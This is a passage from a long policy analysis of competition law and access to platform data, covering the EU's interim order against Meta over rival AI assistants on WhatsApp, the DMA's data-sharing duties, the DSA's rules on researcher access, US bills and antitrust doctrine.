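Meta publicly objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free, and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", as quoted by Chan (2026) in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. OpenAI does not need a subsidy, but Meta's own policy made the replies free until October 2025, and the order also covers startups such as Agentik. Meta's point would be stronger if the assistants' traffic had grown so much that the old price no longer covered the cost of carrying it.

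During the investigation, Meta argued that AI companies did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the new fees had restored access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The first argument has some factual support, since ChatGPT became the leading assistant mainly through its own website and app. But after *Android Auto*, it is not enough for Meta to show that its rivals can survive without WhatsApp.

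All of these findings are provisional. To issue a temporary order, the Commission needs to find only an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) also finds only at first sight that Meta has been dominant in the market for consumer communication apps since at least January 2023. The Commission has issued such an order only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. The main investigation has no deadline, and the Commission could still clear Meta.

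Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May. Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, describe the appeal as a test of the Commission's rare use of temporary orders. A Commission decision stays in force during an appeal unless the court agrees to suspend it.

The *IMS Health* dispute is somewhat encouraging for Meta. In 2001 the Commission temporarily ordered IMS to license its map, and the court suspended the order within weeks, partly because its legal basis was in serious doubt. The WhatsApp order also depends on a new reading of the law. But Meta has a weaker argument about harm, because IMS faced having to license its intellectual property to direct competitors, while Meta has to resume a service it was providing months earlier.

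The law may also change while Meta waits. In April 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina advised the Court of Justice that *Bronner* could still apply to a publicly funded Bulgarian gas pipeline. The Court had not ruled by early November. If it follows her advice, Meta will have a recent example of the Court declining to widen the exceptions to *Bronner*, though the case does not concern a platform built for outside developers.

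### Italy acts first

Italy's competition authority began investigating Meta before the Commission did, at first because Meta had built its own assistant into WhatsApp. On November 25, 2025, it expanded the investigation to cover Meta's ban on rival assistants and started work on a temporary order. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* argues that the ban fell squarely within the *Android Auto* ruling, since Meta had created the API for other businesses.

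The Italian authority imposed its order in December, six months before the Commission imposed its own. Because of the Italian order, the Commission left Italy out of its February objections, according to SCL's *European Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion*. The Commission has since absorbed the Italian investigation, and its case now covers the whole European Economic Area, according to European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta's antitrust breach*. Both orders are temporary measures by competition authorities that read the same judgment in the same way, so they are not two independent court rulings confirming the same theory.

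### Access to users and access to data in the French opinion

France's competition authority examined the wider market for AI agents, which are assistants that can plan and carry out tasks, in an opinion of July 17, 2026. It found that a new company can enter fairly easily by using someone else's model, but that growing is harder because the company has to reach users. It gives Meta AI in WhatsApp, Microsoft's Copilot in Office and Google's Gemini in Android as examples of the advantage that established companies have (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026).

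OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). A defender of Meta could argue that a messaging app with an enormous audience has not made Meta AI a leader, so excluding others from the app can hardly decide the market. The Commission would answer that losing a route to users hurts smaller companies most, because they lack ChatGPT's fame.

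The French opinion treats data as a separate barrier. According to *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence's summary of the opinion, integrated companies hold large and growing datasets that competitors cannot reasonably replicate, although this matters less for specialised agents. The authority urged companies to make their services work with outside agents and to let users move their own data between agents. It did not recommend that platforms hand over their users' posts in bulk.

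The French authority also recognised that an API may not be enough. BTW Media reports that it distinguished formal access from equivalent access, since an outside agent may be able to connect to a company's services and still face more complicated permissions and data formats than the company's own agent. The Commission made a similar judgment about Meta when it considered the price of access as well as the formal offer. The French opinion is only advisory, and PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* notes that it does not accuse any company of breaking the law.

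### Is a data API built for third parties?

The WhatsApp order concerns AI assistants' access to people on WhatsApp. An assistant there receives the messages that its own users send it, but Meta does not have to give OpenAI anyone's chats with friends or supply posts from Facebook or Instagram. A company that wants a million Reddit posts would have to persuade a court to extend *Android Auto*, which concerned connecting a service to a platform, to cover supplying content.

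There is a good argument for the extension, because a public API has little purpose except to serve outside programs. Reddit and Twitter published instructions for theirs, issued keys and let developers build businesses on them for years. In *Android Auto*, the Court treated access already given to others as evidence that Google had built the system for third parties. A long list of approved developers would be the same kind of evidence. The concern about investment is also weaker, because users wrote the posts without pay.

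The platform would answer that the API only delivers the posts. The platform collected them for its own site, much as Mediaprint built its network for its own newspapers, and later let some outsiders use them. If offering an API turned everything behind it into shared infrastructure, *Bronner* would protect only companies that had never given outsiders access. The platform could add that JuicePass would have made Android Auto more useful to drivers, whereas a copied archive can replace visits to the site that produced it. Access to the archive therefore looks more like the licence in *IMS Health*, where the competitor needed to offer something new.

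A court might settle this by asking who used the API and what the platform originally allowed. A reading app such as Apollo has the strongest claim, since it connected users to Reddit and sent their posts, votes and messages back to it. An analytics company that bought a feed for years can at least show that the platform meant to supply companies like it. An AI developer that wants one large copy of the data for training has the weakest claim, especially if the API's terms always forbade that use. Meta could not rely on such a clause against general-purpose assistants, because its terms did not restrict them before October 2025.

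Any claimant would also have to prove dominance, which the DMA does not require. That would be much easier against WhatsApp than against Reddit or X. The platform could still try to justify closing the API. In *Android Auto*, the Court accepted that security and technical reasons can justify refusing access. A platform supplying posts in bulk would also have privacy reasons, because the users who wrote them are not parties to the deal and may have deleted or regretted their posts.

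### Abuse towards the users themselves

EU law can also treat a platform's handling of data as an abuse of its own users. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from requiring users to let it combine their Facebook data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites. Facebook argued that only data protection authorities could enforce the GDPR, the EU's privacy law.

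The Court of Justice disagreed on July 4, 2023, in *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt*. Agence Europe's *Competition authority of an EU country may, under certain conditions* reported that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs to in order to decide whether a dominant firm has abused its position. McDermott's *EU Top Court* explains that the competition authority must first check whether a data protection authority has ruled on the same or similar conduct. It must not depart from such a ruling, and must consult the data protection authority if in doubt. The Bundeskartellamt closed the case in October 2024, after Meta had given users more control over how it combines their data.

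The German case limited what data Facebook could collect and combine, but it gave developers and competitors no access to that data. The same theory could even work against wider access. If a dominant platform required users to accept the sale of their posts to AI companies in order to stay on the network, a competition authority could examine whether that condition exploits them, and the remedy might lead to fewer licences.

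## What do the newer platform laws add?

The FTC's case against Meta failed at market definition, a step that an EU law does not require for the largest platforms. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, the European Commission designates companies as "gatekeepers", mainly on the basis of size. Gatekeepers must follow a fixed list of duties, several of which concern data.

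### Designation by size

The DMA applies to ten kinds of "core platform service", including social networks, search engines, messaging services and operating systems. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if:

1. it had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states;
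2. that service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and at least 10,000 business users a year; and
3. the service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company that meets these thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which normally designates it within 45 working days of receiving complete information. The company then has six months to comply. Nobody has to show that a particular refusal harmed competition. The company may argue that it is an exception, but under the law's recitals the Commission disregards arguments about market definition or efficiency. The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds after investigating matters such as network effects, switching costs and advantages from data.

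Most of the duties come from earlier European antitrust cases, according to *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (Stiehle, Funke and colleagues, 2026). The main change is in timing. Enel asked Google for access to Android Auto in 2018, but the Court of Justice did not explain how antitrust law applied until 2025. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) argues that case-by-case enforcement would have taken much longer and cost more than the DMA to achieve the same results, if it could have achieved them at all. The Commission is judging a law it proposed and enforces, but the Enel case suggests it is right about how long case-by-case enforcement would have taken.

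The DMA's fixed duties still have to be enforced, and by April 2026 the Commission had opened seven investigations into non-compliance. Two had ended in fines, for Apple and Meta, one had closed after Apple changed its practices, and four were still open. The duties also do not cover everything a gatekeeper might do. WhatsApp was already subject to the DMA when Meta banned rival AI assistants from it, but the Commission used ordinary antitrust law to order Meta to let them back in.

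### Which social platforms are covered?

In spring 2026, seven gatekeepers had 23 designated services between them. Four of the services were social networks: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. YouTube was designated as a video-sharing service, and WhatsApp and Messenger as messaging services. The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* lists neither X nor Reddit.

Reddit's worldwide revenue in 2024 was about $1.3 billion, far below the turnover threshold, so the presumption could apply to it only if its market value were high enough. X met the thresholds and notified the Commission in early 2024, but argued that it did not meet one of the three underlying criteria for a gatekeeper, because it was not an important gateway between businesses and their customers.

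X said that it was much smaller than its rivals and that its users were becoming less engaged. *X's online social networking service not designated as gatekeeper* (Radel-Cormann, 2024) reports that X claimed to be about 133% smaller than Facebook or Instagram. Nothing can be more than 100% smaller, so X presumably meant that each of them was 133% larger. The Commission noticed large discrepancies between sources on size and did not pursue that argument, but it thought the engagement figures were serious enough to investigate. On October 16, 2024, it decided not to designate X, because its investigation had shown that X "is not an important gateway for business users to reach end users".

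That conclusion has little to do with data, because the DMA's test measures how important a platform is to businesses that sell to its users, not to a trading firm that needs its live posts. The DMA therefore does not cover either company whose API prices caused the 2023 disputes, although the Commission has said it will keep monitoring X.

### Four duties to share data or connect

| Duty | Who may ask | What they get | Terms |
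|---|---|---|---|
| Portability, Article 6(9) | A user, or a company the user authorises | Data the user provided or generated by using the service | Free, continuous and in real time |
| Business data, Article 6(10) | A business user, or a company it authorises | Data from its own activity and from people who engage with its products | Free, continuous and in real time; personal data only if the person opts in |
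| Search data, Article 6(11) | A rival search engine | Rankings, queries, clicks and views | Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms; personal data anonymised |
| Messaging, Article 7 | Another service that offers or intends to offer messaging in the EU | A connection for messages and files, and later for calls | Free, with the same level of security |

EU privacy law already lets people obtain a copy of data they gave a company. Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act adds a continuing feed, which a user can send straight to another company. Meta, for example, lets users schedule daily, monthly or yearly transfers for up to three years. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that thousands of people are downloading their data and that around 40 outside companies have connected to the gatekeepers' portability APIs. Very few people seem to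 have used the right, given that a service needs 45 million monthly users to meet the gatekeeper threshold, though the Commission presents these figures as tangible progress.

**Business data.** A business user is anyone who uses the platform commercially or professionally to provide goods or services to others. TikTok, for example, gives businesses figures on likes, views and shares by people who interacted directly with their content. A business user's right to data covers its own products and customers, but not a competitor's page.

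**Search data.** Suppose someone searches for running shoes, sees ten results and clicks the fourth. A rival search engine can ask for the query, the order of the results and the click, to help it learn which results people find useful. It does not get the text of the ten pages. Google Search is the only designated search engine. Google's first offer to license the data had no meaningful uptake. Potential customers told the Commission that the dataset was too narrow, that anonymisation had removed much of its value, and that the price and other terms needed to improve. In July 2026 the Commission adopted a binding decision on how Google must share the data.

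**Messaging.** A gatekeeper must let its users exchange texts, images, voice messages, videos and files one-to-one with users of another service. It must extend this to groups after two years and to voice and video calls after four. It must also publish its technical terms and fulfil a reasonable request to connect within three months. Users on both sides choose whether to take part, and the gatekeeper may share only the personal data strictly necessary for the connection. A new service can therefore reach WhatsApp's users without obtaining their old conversations.

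Two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket, began exchanging messages with WhatsApp in November 2025. Several others have expressed interest but have not connected. The duty does not apply to email services such as Gmail and Outlook.com, which the Commission declined to designate, partly because email already runs on open standards.

### A user who wants to leave Instagram

Suppose a photographer wants to move from Instagram to a new network. Under Article 6(9) she can authorise the new network to collect her photographs, captions and likes, and to keep collecting what she posts on Instagram while she tries the new network. Instagram cannot charge her or the new network for this.

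The list of accounts she follows also seems to be covered, since she generated it by using Instagram. She has no right to transfer the posts those people wrote, and it is less clear whether she can transfer the comments her friends left under her photographs. If her friends also authorise transfers to the new network, it can compare their lists and show them who has joined. That would restore part of what Facebook's Find Friends API once did for apps like Circle, but only among people who make the effort to move their data.

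The photographer would still leave most of her audience behind. The DMA does not require Instagram to show her new posts to her old followers, because Article 7 covers only messaging. The Commission had to consider extending it to social networks. A study completed for the Commission in December 2025 examined two forms of interoperability, the ability of separate services to exchange data and work together. Horizontal interoperability would let her Instagram followers see posts she makes on another network. Vertical interoperability would let outside companies offer services such as content moderation or polls inside Instagram.

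The study found both kinds of interoperability technically feasible, with varying difficulty, but evidence of demand was mixed. In a survey covering all 27 member states, consumers were more interested in vertical interoperability. The Commission concluded that extending interoperability to social networks would be premature. Surveys may understate demand for something people have never used, but messaging interoperability has started slowly, which gives the Commission some reason to wait.

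### A business that wants its page's data

A bakery with a Facebook page is in the strongest position of the four applicants. Article 6(10) of the Digital Markets Act entitles it to data on how people use its page, free of charge and in real time, and it can authorise an analytics company to collect that data. Before the Act, Facebook could decide how much of the data to provide.

Data about identifiable customers is harder to get, because each customer has to consent. If the bakery has 10,000 followers and 3% agree, it receives individual data on 300 people and only combined figures for the rest. The wording and placement of the request could greatly change that percentage. Bologa (2026) points out in *EU Tech Rules Pit Privacy Against Competition* that a merchant's right does little good if getting valid consent becomes "an obstacle course". The European Data Protection Board and European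 Commission (2025) published draft guidelines on how the DMA fits with EU privacy law. In March 2026, the European Commission (2026) expected to adopt a final version in the last quarter of the year.

### A rival network that wants every public post

None of the four duties gives a competitor a platform's whole archive. The competitor could invite people to move their own data under Article 6(9), as the photographer did. If a million Facebook users agreed, it would receive only what they had contributed. Even on a platform with the minimum of 45 million EU users, a million people would be about 2% of users. The people who agree are also likely to have already decided to leave the platform, so the competitor would learn little about those who haven't, who are the users it most needs.

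The developer of a Facebook reading app, similar to Apollo for Reddit, might instead rely on Article 6(12). It requires designated app stores, search engines and social networks to give business users access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) conditions. The developer would argue that it is a business user because it needs the network to serve its own customers. Facebook would answer that the provision covers access to the network as a place to reach people, not the price of a data feed.

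The text does not settle this. The Commission has been discussing with gatekeepers who counts as a business user of a social network, mainly in connection with musicians' pay. All the gatekeepers involved say the provision does not cover payment or licensing for content. Their position would help a developer who argues that API fees are not payment for content, but hurt one who wants a licence to copy posts.

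### An AI developer that wants a training corpus

An AI developer has no better right to the archive than the rival network. It can ask individual users to authorise transfers, and some intermediaries already collect data this way. Fabric, for instance, helps people move their data from the gatekeepers and share parts of it with AI services. This may work well for an assistant that needs to know one person's tastes, but it is a slow way to collect billions of posts for training a general model.

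A developer whose chatbot includes a search engine might also seek search data under Article 6(11), but it would get queries and clicks, not posts. During the Commission's review, several companies said access to data was critical for competing AI services. Some wanted new sharing duties, while others thought public datasets reduced the problem. The Commission decided not to propose changes to the DMA for now.

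The DMA may affect competition in AI more by restricting gatekeepers than by giving their rivals data. Article 5(2) bars gatekeepers from combining personal data from different services without the user's consent, and the Commission has been discussing with gatekeepers how this applies to training AI models. For some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users refuse consent. If Meta cannot freely combine personal data from Facebook and Instagram, its advantage over a new AI company shrinks, even though the new company receives no data.

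All four applicants would fail if they brought these claims against Reddit or X. A user of either platform would still have the right to a copy of her personal data under ordinary EU privacy law.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany added Section 19a to its competition act in 2021, before the EU adopted the DMA. The Bundeskartellamt first decides whether a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets", a status that lasts five years. It considers factors such as the company's finances, presence in related markets and access to data. It does not have to prove dominance in any one market. By 2024 it had designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

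The label imposes no duties by itself. The Bundeskartellamt must issue a second decision prohibiting a particular practice from a list, which includes hindering competition by refusing interoperability or data portability. The company then has to prove that its conduct is justified. A network denied a connection to Facebook could therefore ask the German authority to order one, which Article 7 of the DMA does not provide for, but it would have no right to one. The DMA allows national competition rules like these to impose further obligations on gatekeepers.

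The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) more choice over the rules. The CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity only if its worldwide turnover exceeds £25 billion or its UK turnover exceeds £1 billion. It must also find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The DMA mostly avoids this kind of inquiry into market power.

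After designating a company, the CMA writes conduct requirements for it. These can require fair terms, or forbid the company to restrict interoperability or use data unfairly. The CMA's first designations, in October 2025, covered Google's search service and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google. None covered a social network, so the act gave nobody a right to access posts on one.

### Access for researchers

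The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a separate route to platform data. The DSA is not a competition law; it regulates how platforms handle illegal content and risks to society. The access route applies to "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's list of these includes LinkedIn, and X has been on it since 2023, although the DMA does not cover X.

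Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two kinds of access to platform data. Qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can get data that is public on the platform, in real time where technically possible. To get data that is not public, a researcher at a research organisation applies to a national regulator, which checks the project and orders the platform to provide the necessary data. Detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025.

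In both cases the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. A university team studying election rumours on X may qualify, but a company that wants the same posts to train a commercial model does not.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the DSA that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission objected, among other things, that X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping. Academics who could not afford Twitter's API in 2023 may therefore have gained more from the DSA than from any competition rule, at least for research on risks in Europe.

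### Bills in the United States

American developers and rival networks still depend on antitrust and state law, because Congress has not passed either of its two main bills on platform access. The ACCESS Act (Augmenting Compatibility and Competition by Enabling Service Switching) deals most directly with user-generated data. The 2021 House version would have covered platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States, if the owner's annual sales or market value exceeded $600 billion and other businesses depended on the platform to reach customers. Facebook was the obvious target, and the bill would not have covered Reddit, which was far too small.

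The bill would have required these platforms to maintain interfaces that let users move their data and competing services interoperate. The photographer leaving Instagram might have been able to stay in touch with her followers there, which the DMA does not guarantee. The FTC would have set standards with the help of technical committees. A competitor could have used the data it received only to keep the services working together or to protect privacy and security, so the AI developer could not have used the connection to build a training corpus. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June 2021, but the full House never voted on it.

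The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) would mainly stop large platforms from favouring their own products. It would also forbid them to block a business user's access to data generated by its own activity on the platform, much as Article 6(10) does in Europe, or to withhold features that competing products need to interoperate. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16 to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate did not vote on it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2023.

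AICOA would let a platform defend a refusal by proving that it was necessary for privacy or security. Null and Slover (2026), in *Digital Competition and Data Security Are Critical Complements, Not Rivals*, worry that a platform might have to pay for long litigation to prove this, and might drop a legitimate protection instead. They prefer Japan's law on mobile operating systems, under which a regulator assesses each refusal. Writing in November 2026, they described AICOA as a bill that Congress had considered, and also mentioned a similar California bill, the BASED Act.

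## What gaps do critics see, and what do defenders answer?

Critics say American courts read the Sherman Act so narrowly that it rarely applies to data restrictions. Many defenders accept that description but think courts are right to let platforms make most decisions about data access.

### A duty to deal that rarely applies

A monopolist may generally close its API unless it gives up short-term profit to exclude a competitor. Drivas would relax the rule for bans on scraping public pages, because he thinks the Supreme Court's reasons in *Trinko* hardly apply to them. A judge would not have to set a price, since the platform already shows the pages to everyone for free. The scraper and the platform would have nothing to negotiate, which would leave them little opportunity to collude. The platform has also decided that free publication is worthwhile because it attracts visitors, so having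 to tolerate bots should not discourage it from investing.

Under this proposal, a court that had found monopoly power would ask why the platform banned the scraper and then weigh the ban's effects on competition. It would consider whether the platform allowed other bots, whether the data was available elsewhere, and whether the scraper was building something new or a copy of the site. The platform could defend the ban by citing privacy, strain on its servers or free-riding.

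hiQ would have had a mixed case. LinkedIn let Google and Bing copy the profiles it denied to hiQ, and the Ninth Circuit remarked in 2019 that banning only potential competitors "may well be considered unfair competition". But employers had other information about their staff, so the ban may have done little harm to competition.

The antitrust scholars Daniel Sokol and Roisin Comerford, whom Drivas quotes, warn that using antitrust law against companies that hold data could reduce competition and innovation. LinkedIn similarly argued that platforms forced to admit scrapers would put their pages behind passwords. Drivas thought this unlikely, because any company that could profit from requiring a password would already do so. That was a reasonable guess in 2019, but Reddit now plans to put most of its site behind a login. AI companies will pay for posts, which makes closed pages worth more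 than they were then. His balancing test would also leave platforms unsure in advance which bans are lawful, as he concedes.

Erik Hovenkamp thinks courts need separate rules for two kinds of refusal. He imagines a company whose satellites are the only source of fast internet in rural areas. If it refuses to let another internet provider use them, it protects the business it built them for. Hovenkamp calls this a primary refusal. If it blocks other companies' internet phone services so that its customers must use its own, it extends its power into a second market. He calls this a secondary refusal and compares it to tying, in which a firm sells one product only to customers who also buy another from it.

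Hovenkamp thinks judges should stay reluctant to intervene in primary refusals, because a company might not launch satellites if it expects to have to share them with rivals. Ordering the company to carry other phone services, which it had denied in a secondary refusal, threatens investment much less because the company keeps its internet monopoly. Courts nevertheless apply the same test to both kinds of refusal. Hovenkamp argues that primary refusals exclude rivals so routinely that courts had to add demanding proof requirements to avoid condemning them, and that these requirements now defeat good claims against secondary refusals too.

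His distinction would divide the main data disputes roughly like this:

| Dispute | What the excluded company offered | Kind of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Circle and Facebook | A competing social network | Primary |
| Bright Data and X | Copies of the posts X sells | Primary |
| Novell and Microsoft | A word processor for Windows | Secondary |
| hiQ and LinkedIn | Predictions about employees | Secondary |
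| Apollo and Reddit | An app for reading Reddit | Secondary |

The comparison with tying is weaker for a free service. Hovenkamp's satellite company still collects its internet subscription when a customer makes calls through another company's service. Reddit depends on advertisements, which Apollo's users did not see, so without a fee from Apollo it would have earned nothing from serving them. A secondary product can also grow into a primary rival, for instance if a popular reading app starts its own forums. The platform would then say that its restrictions had protected its main business from the start.

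The law professor Nikolas Guggenberger argued in *Essential Platforms* (2021) that courts should revive the essential facilities doctrine for dominant digital platforms. This would help a company like hiQ, because the doctrine does not require earlier dealings or a sacrifice of profit.

Drivas shares Guggenberger's aim but rejects the essential facilities doctrine, partly because it seldom succeeds. Plaintiffs won seven of the 82 notable cases in one sample. He also thinks the doctrine gives platforms less room to justify themselves and creates broader precedents. A ruling that LinkedIn's profiles are essential would help every later company that wanted them, whereas a ruling about LinkedIn's motives towards hiQ would mostly concern hiQ. Judges who worry about ordering too much sharing would probably prefer the narrower ruling.

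This gap comes from precedent. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolising and does not mention earlier dealings or sacrificed profit, so the Supreme Court could widen the duty to deal without new legislation.

### Open first, closed later

Platforms have a reason to open their APIs early and close them once developers depend on them. Sharma, in *Concentrated Digital Markets, Restrictive APIs, and the Fight for Internet Interoperability*, explains that outside apps bring a platform traffic and data, but that these benefits shrink once it has a critical mass of users. An app that brings in 100,000 people would grow a network of one million users by 10%, but a network of 100 million by only 0.1%. The larger platform may care more about the users the app could take away.

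The usual defence is that a company may change its business model. Shops often open with low prices and raise them later without being accused of monopolisation. Developers also gained from the period of open access, often under terms that let the platform end it. A firm that wants more certainty can ask for a long contract, although even PeopleBrowsr's paid contract let Twitter terminate it without giving a reason.

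That defence is convincing for developers who knew the risk, but less so for users, who had no part in the bargain. If outside apps helped a network grow until its users could not easily leave, those users may now face more advertising and fewer alternatives. They would need to show that the closure caused this, but the network might have grown just as large without the apps.

American law is stricter when the original invitation was dishonest. In its 2001 Microsoft decision, the D.C. Circuit held Microsoft liable for misleading developers into believing that programs written with its Java tools would run on other systems. In *Broadcom v. Qualcomm* (2007), the Third Circuit let Broadcom sue over Qualcomm's promise to a standards body to license its patents on fair terms. The body had adopted Qualcomm's technology in reliance on that promise, which Qualcomm allegedly never meant to keep.

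The D.C. Circuit was more cautious a year later in *Rambus v. FTC*, holding that a monopolist does not violate Section 2 merely by using deception to charge more. A developer who relied on these cases against a platform would therefore have to show that the platform made a definite promise of openness, that the promise was false when made, and that it was linked to the platform's monopoly. A vague welcome to developers would not be enough, nor would a sincere promise that the platform abandoned years later.

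Precedent protects platforms that sincerely change their minds, while claims about false promises mostly fail for lack of proof. EU law is stricter, since *Android Auto* made it easier to bring a claim against a dominant firm that built its platform for others to use. In the US, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador has also shown some sympathy for disappointed developers. In *Antitrust for Digital Markets* (2026), he warned that platforms competing with their own business users may disfavour them in ways that upset "contractual commitments or settled expectations". Developers could have such expectations without a promise, though Meador did not say how settled they would have to be.

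### The people who wrote the posts

Cases about data access are usually between a platform and a company that wants its data. The users who wrote the posts are seldom parties, and they have no say in the price when Reddit sells an archive to Google. Critics therefore complain that antitrust law treats users as part of the product.

Antitrust law can protect suppliers as well as buyers. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), the Supreme Court let beet growers sue refiners that had agreed on what to pay for sugar beets. A closer parallel is the 2022 ruling that stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster because the merger would probably have reduced authors' advances for expected best-sellers. Meador would include suppliers in the word "consumer", which he defines as the people "whose business is courted by the alleged monopolist", and a social network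 courts the people who post on it.

Contributors would find it harder than book authors to show what they lost. Book authors could point to advances that publishers already paid, but social networks generally pay nothing for ordinary posts, even when they compete. Meta's users are trying to solve this problem by arguing that a competitive network would have paid people to join.

Reddit's 2024 accounts suggest how much money might be at stake. If the company had divided its non-advertising revenue of about $115 million equally among its roughly 100 million daily users, each would have received about $1.15. If it had divided the same revenue among only the most active 1%, each would have received about $115. Both amounts are small for a lawsuit, except perhaps a class action.

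Opening the data to competitors would not necessarily help contributors either. A scraper does not pay the people whose posts it copies, and if every AI company could scrape Reddit lawfully, Reddit would earn less from licences and have less money to share with contributors. Some users want as many people as possible to read their advice, while others don't want any model trained on it, so a court cannot assume that contributors want what the developer suing the platform wants.

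They have a better claim as users of the service. Some people relied on an outside app because they could not use Reddit's own app. They lost something when the outside app closed, whether or not they had ever written a post. Judge Chen's reasoning in the hiQ case suggests that LinkedIn's members might have been better placed than hiQ to complain that LinkedIn had locked them in.

Contributors who bargained together could face antitrust liability themselves. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a group of lawyers violated antitrust law by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until the District of Columbia raised their fees. Reddit users who agreed to withhold posts until Reddit paid them would risk the same accusation.

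A collective licence might be safer. In a 1979 case brought by the broadcaster CBS, the Supreme Court declined to treat blanket music licences as automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because they gave broadcasters something no single composer could sell. An AI developer might value one licence covering millions of posts for the same reason.

The Sherman Act's wording covers contributors well enough. They mainly lack proof that a restriction on access reduced what they received.

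### Platforms below monopoly size

Section 2 does not reach a platform that has no monopoly and no dangerous probability of acquiring one. In the car dealers' data case, for example, Drivas notes that the developer Authenticom did not argue that either CDK or Reynolds had enough market power for a Section 2 claim. Yet after CDK closed its system to Authenticom, both companies were able to charge significantly more for their own data services. Authenticom had to rely on an alleged agreement between them.

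Twitter and Reddit both introduced steep API fees in the first half of 2023, but a claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act would have had little to rely on without an agreement between them. Two companies may copy each other's prices without breaking Section 1, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint needs more than parallel behaviour to suggest a conspiracy. Twitter and Reddit also had their own reasons to want money that year.

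Defenders say competition disciplines smaller platforms, because a network that treats developers badly will lose them and some of its users to another. Twitter's losses after its change of ownership fit this argument, although the API fees were only one of many possible reasons. Competition did little to discipline Reddit, presumably because most users had never opened a third-party app. That is bad for the developers but does not show that Reddit had a monopoly, since it may be that few users cared enough about the apps to leave.

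Limiting the duty to monopolists also protects smaller networks. If a network with two million users had to share its posts with any competitor that asked, Meta could request them, and a rule meant to help newcomers would give the largest company their data too. The monopoly requirement prevents this, but it also means the duty doesn't help a small developer when a medium-sized platform denies it access.

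This gap comes from the word "monopolize" in Section 2, so judges cannot close it by overruling *Trinko*. Congress would have to amend the Sherman Act, or enforcers would have to use another law.

### Cases that last longer than markets

Few developers can wait as long or spend as much as an antitrust case can require. The FTC sued Facebook in 2020 and lost at trial in 2025. It sued Amazon in 2023, and Ferguson (2026), in *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, expects that case to reach trial in 2027. He also says experts in such cases can cost tens of millions of dollars.

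Some defenders draw the opposite lesson, arguing that if technology changes faster than a court can decide, the court will be correcting a problem that no longer exists. They can point to Meta's case, in which Boasberg found that TikTok and YouTube had changed the market while the FTC was still trying to prove a monopoly in it.

Meador accepts that slow cases are a problem, but he thinks the answer is to fund agencies better and make violations easier to prove. He thinks delay does more harm in fast-moving markets because network effects can turn an early advantage into a lasting one. He also expects AI to speed up document review and economic analysis. This should help, though faster document review will not settle how to define the relevant market.

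Litigation accounts for only part of the delay. More than nine years passed between Facebook's decision to cut off Circle and the D.C. Circuit's ruling against the states, and the FTC and the states did not sue until three-quarters of the way through that period. By contrast, Italy ordered Meta to readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp about two months after Meta announced its ban, and the European Commission did so after about eight months.

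American courts can also issue temporary orders, but a plaintiff usually has to show that it is likely to win. The narrow duty to deal makes that difficult, so the first gap worsens this one. The rest of this gap comes from slow enforcement and the burden of proof.

### Could the FTC's other authority help?

Sharma argues that the FTC should use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Her model is data security, where the FTC brought a series of cases against companies with poor security and other companies came to treat the results as standards. Cases about APIs, perhaps starting with Facebook, could similarly show developers and platforms what counts as an unfair restriction.

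The Act's history supports a broad reading. Congress passed it in 1914, partly because it thought courts had interpreted the Sherman Act too narrowly. According to Ferguson, Congress replaced the familiar legal term "unfair competition" with a new phrase, whose meaning "continues to bedevil the Commission, courts, and businesses". The phrase does not mention monopoly power. In 1931, however, the Supreme Court held that an unfair method must injure competition, so a developer's loss alone is not enough. Congress added the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in 1938 to reach conduct that harms consumers without harming a competitor.

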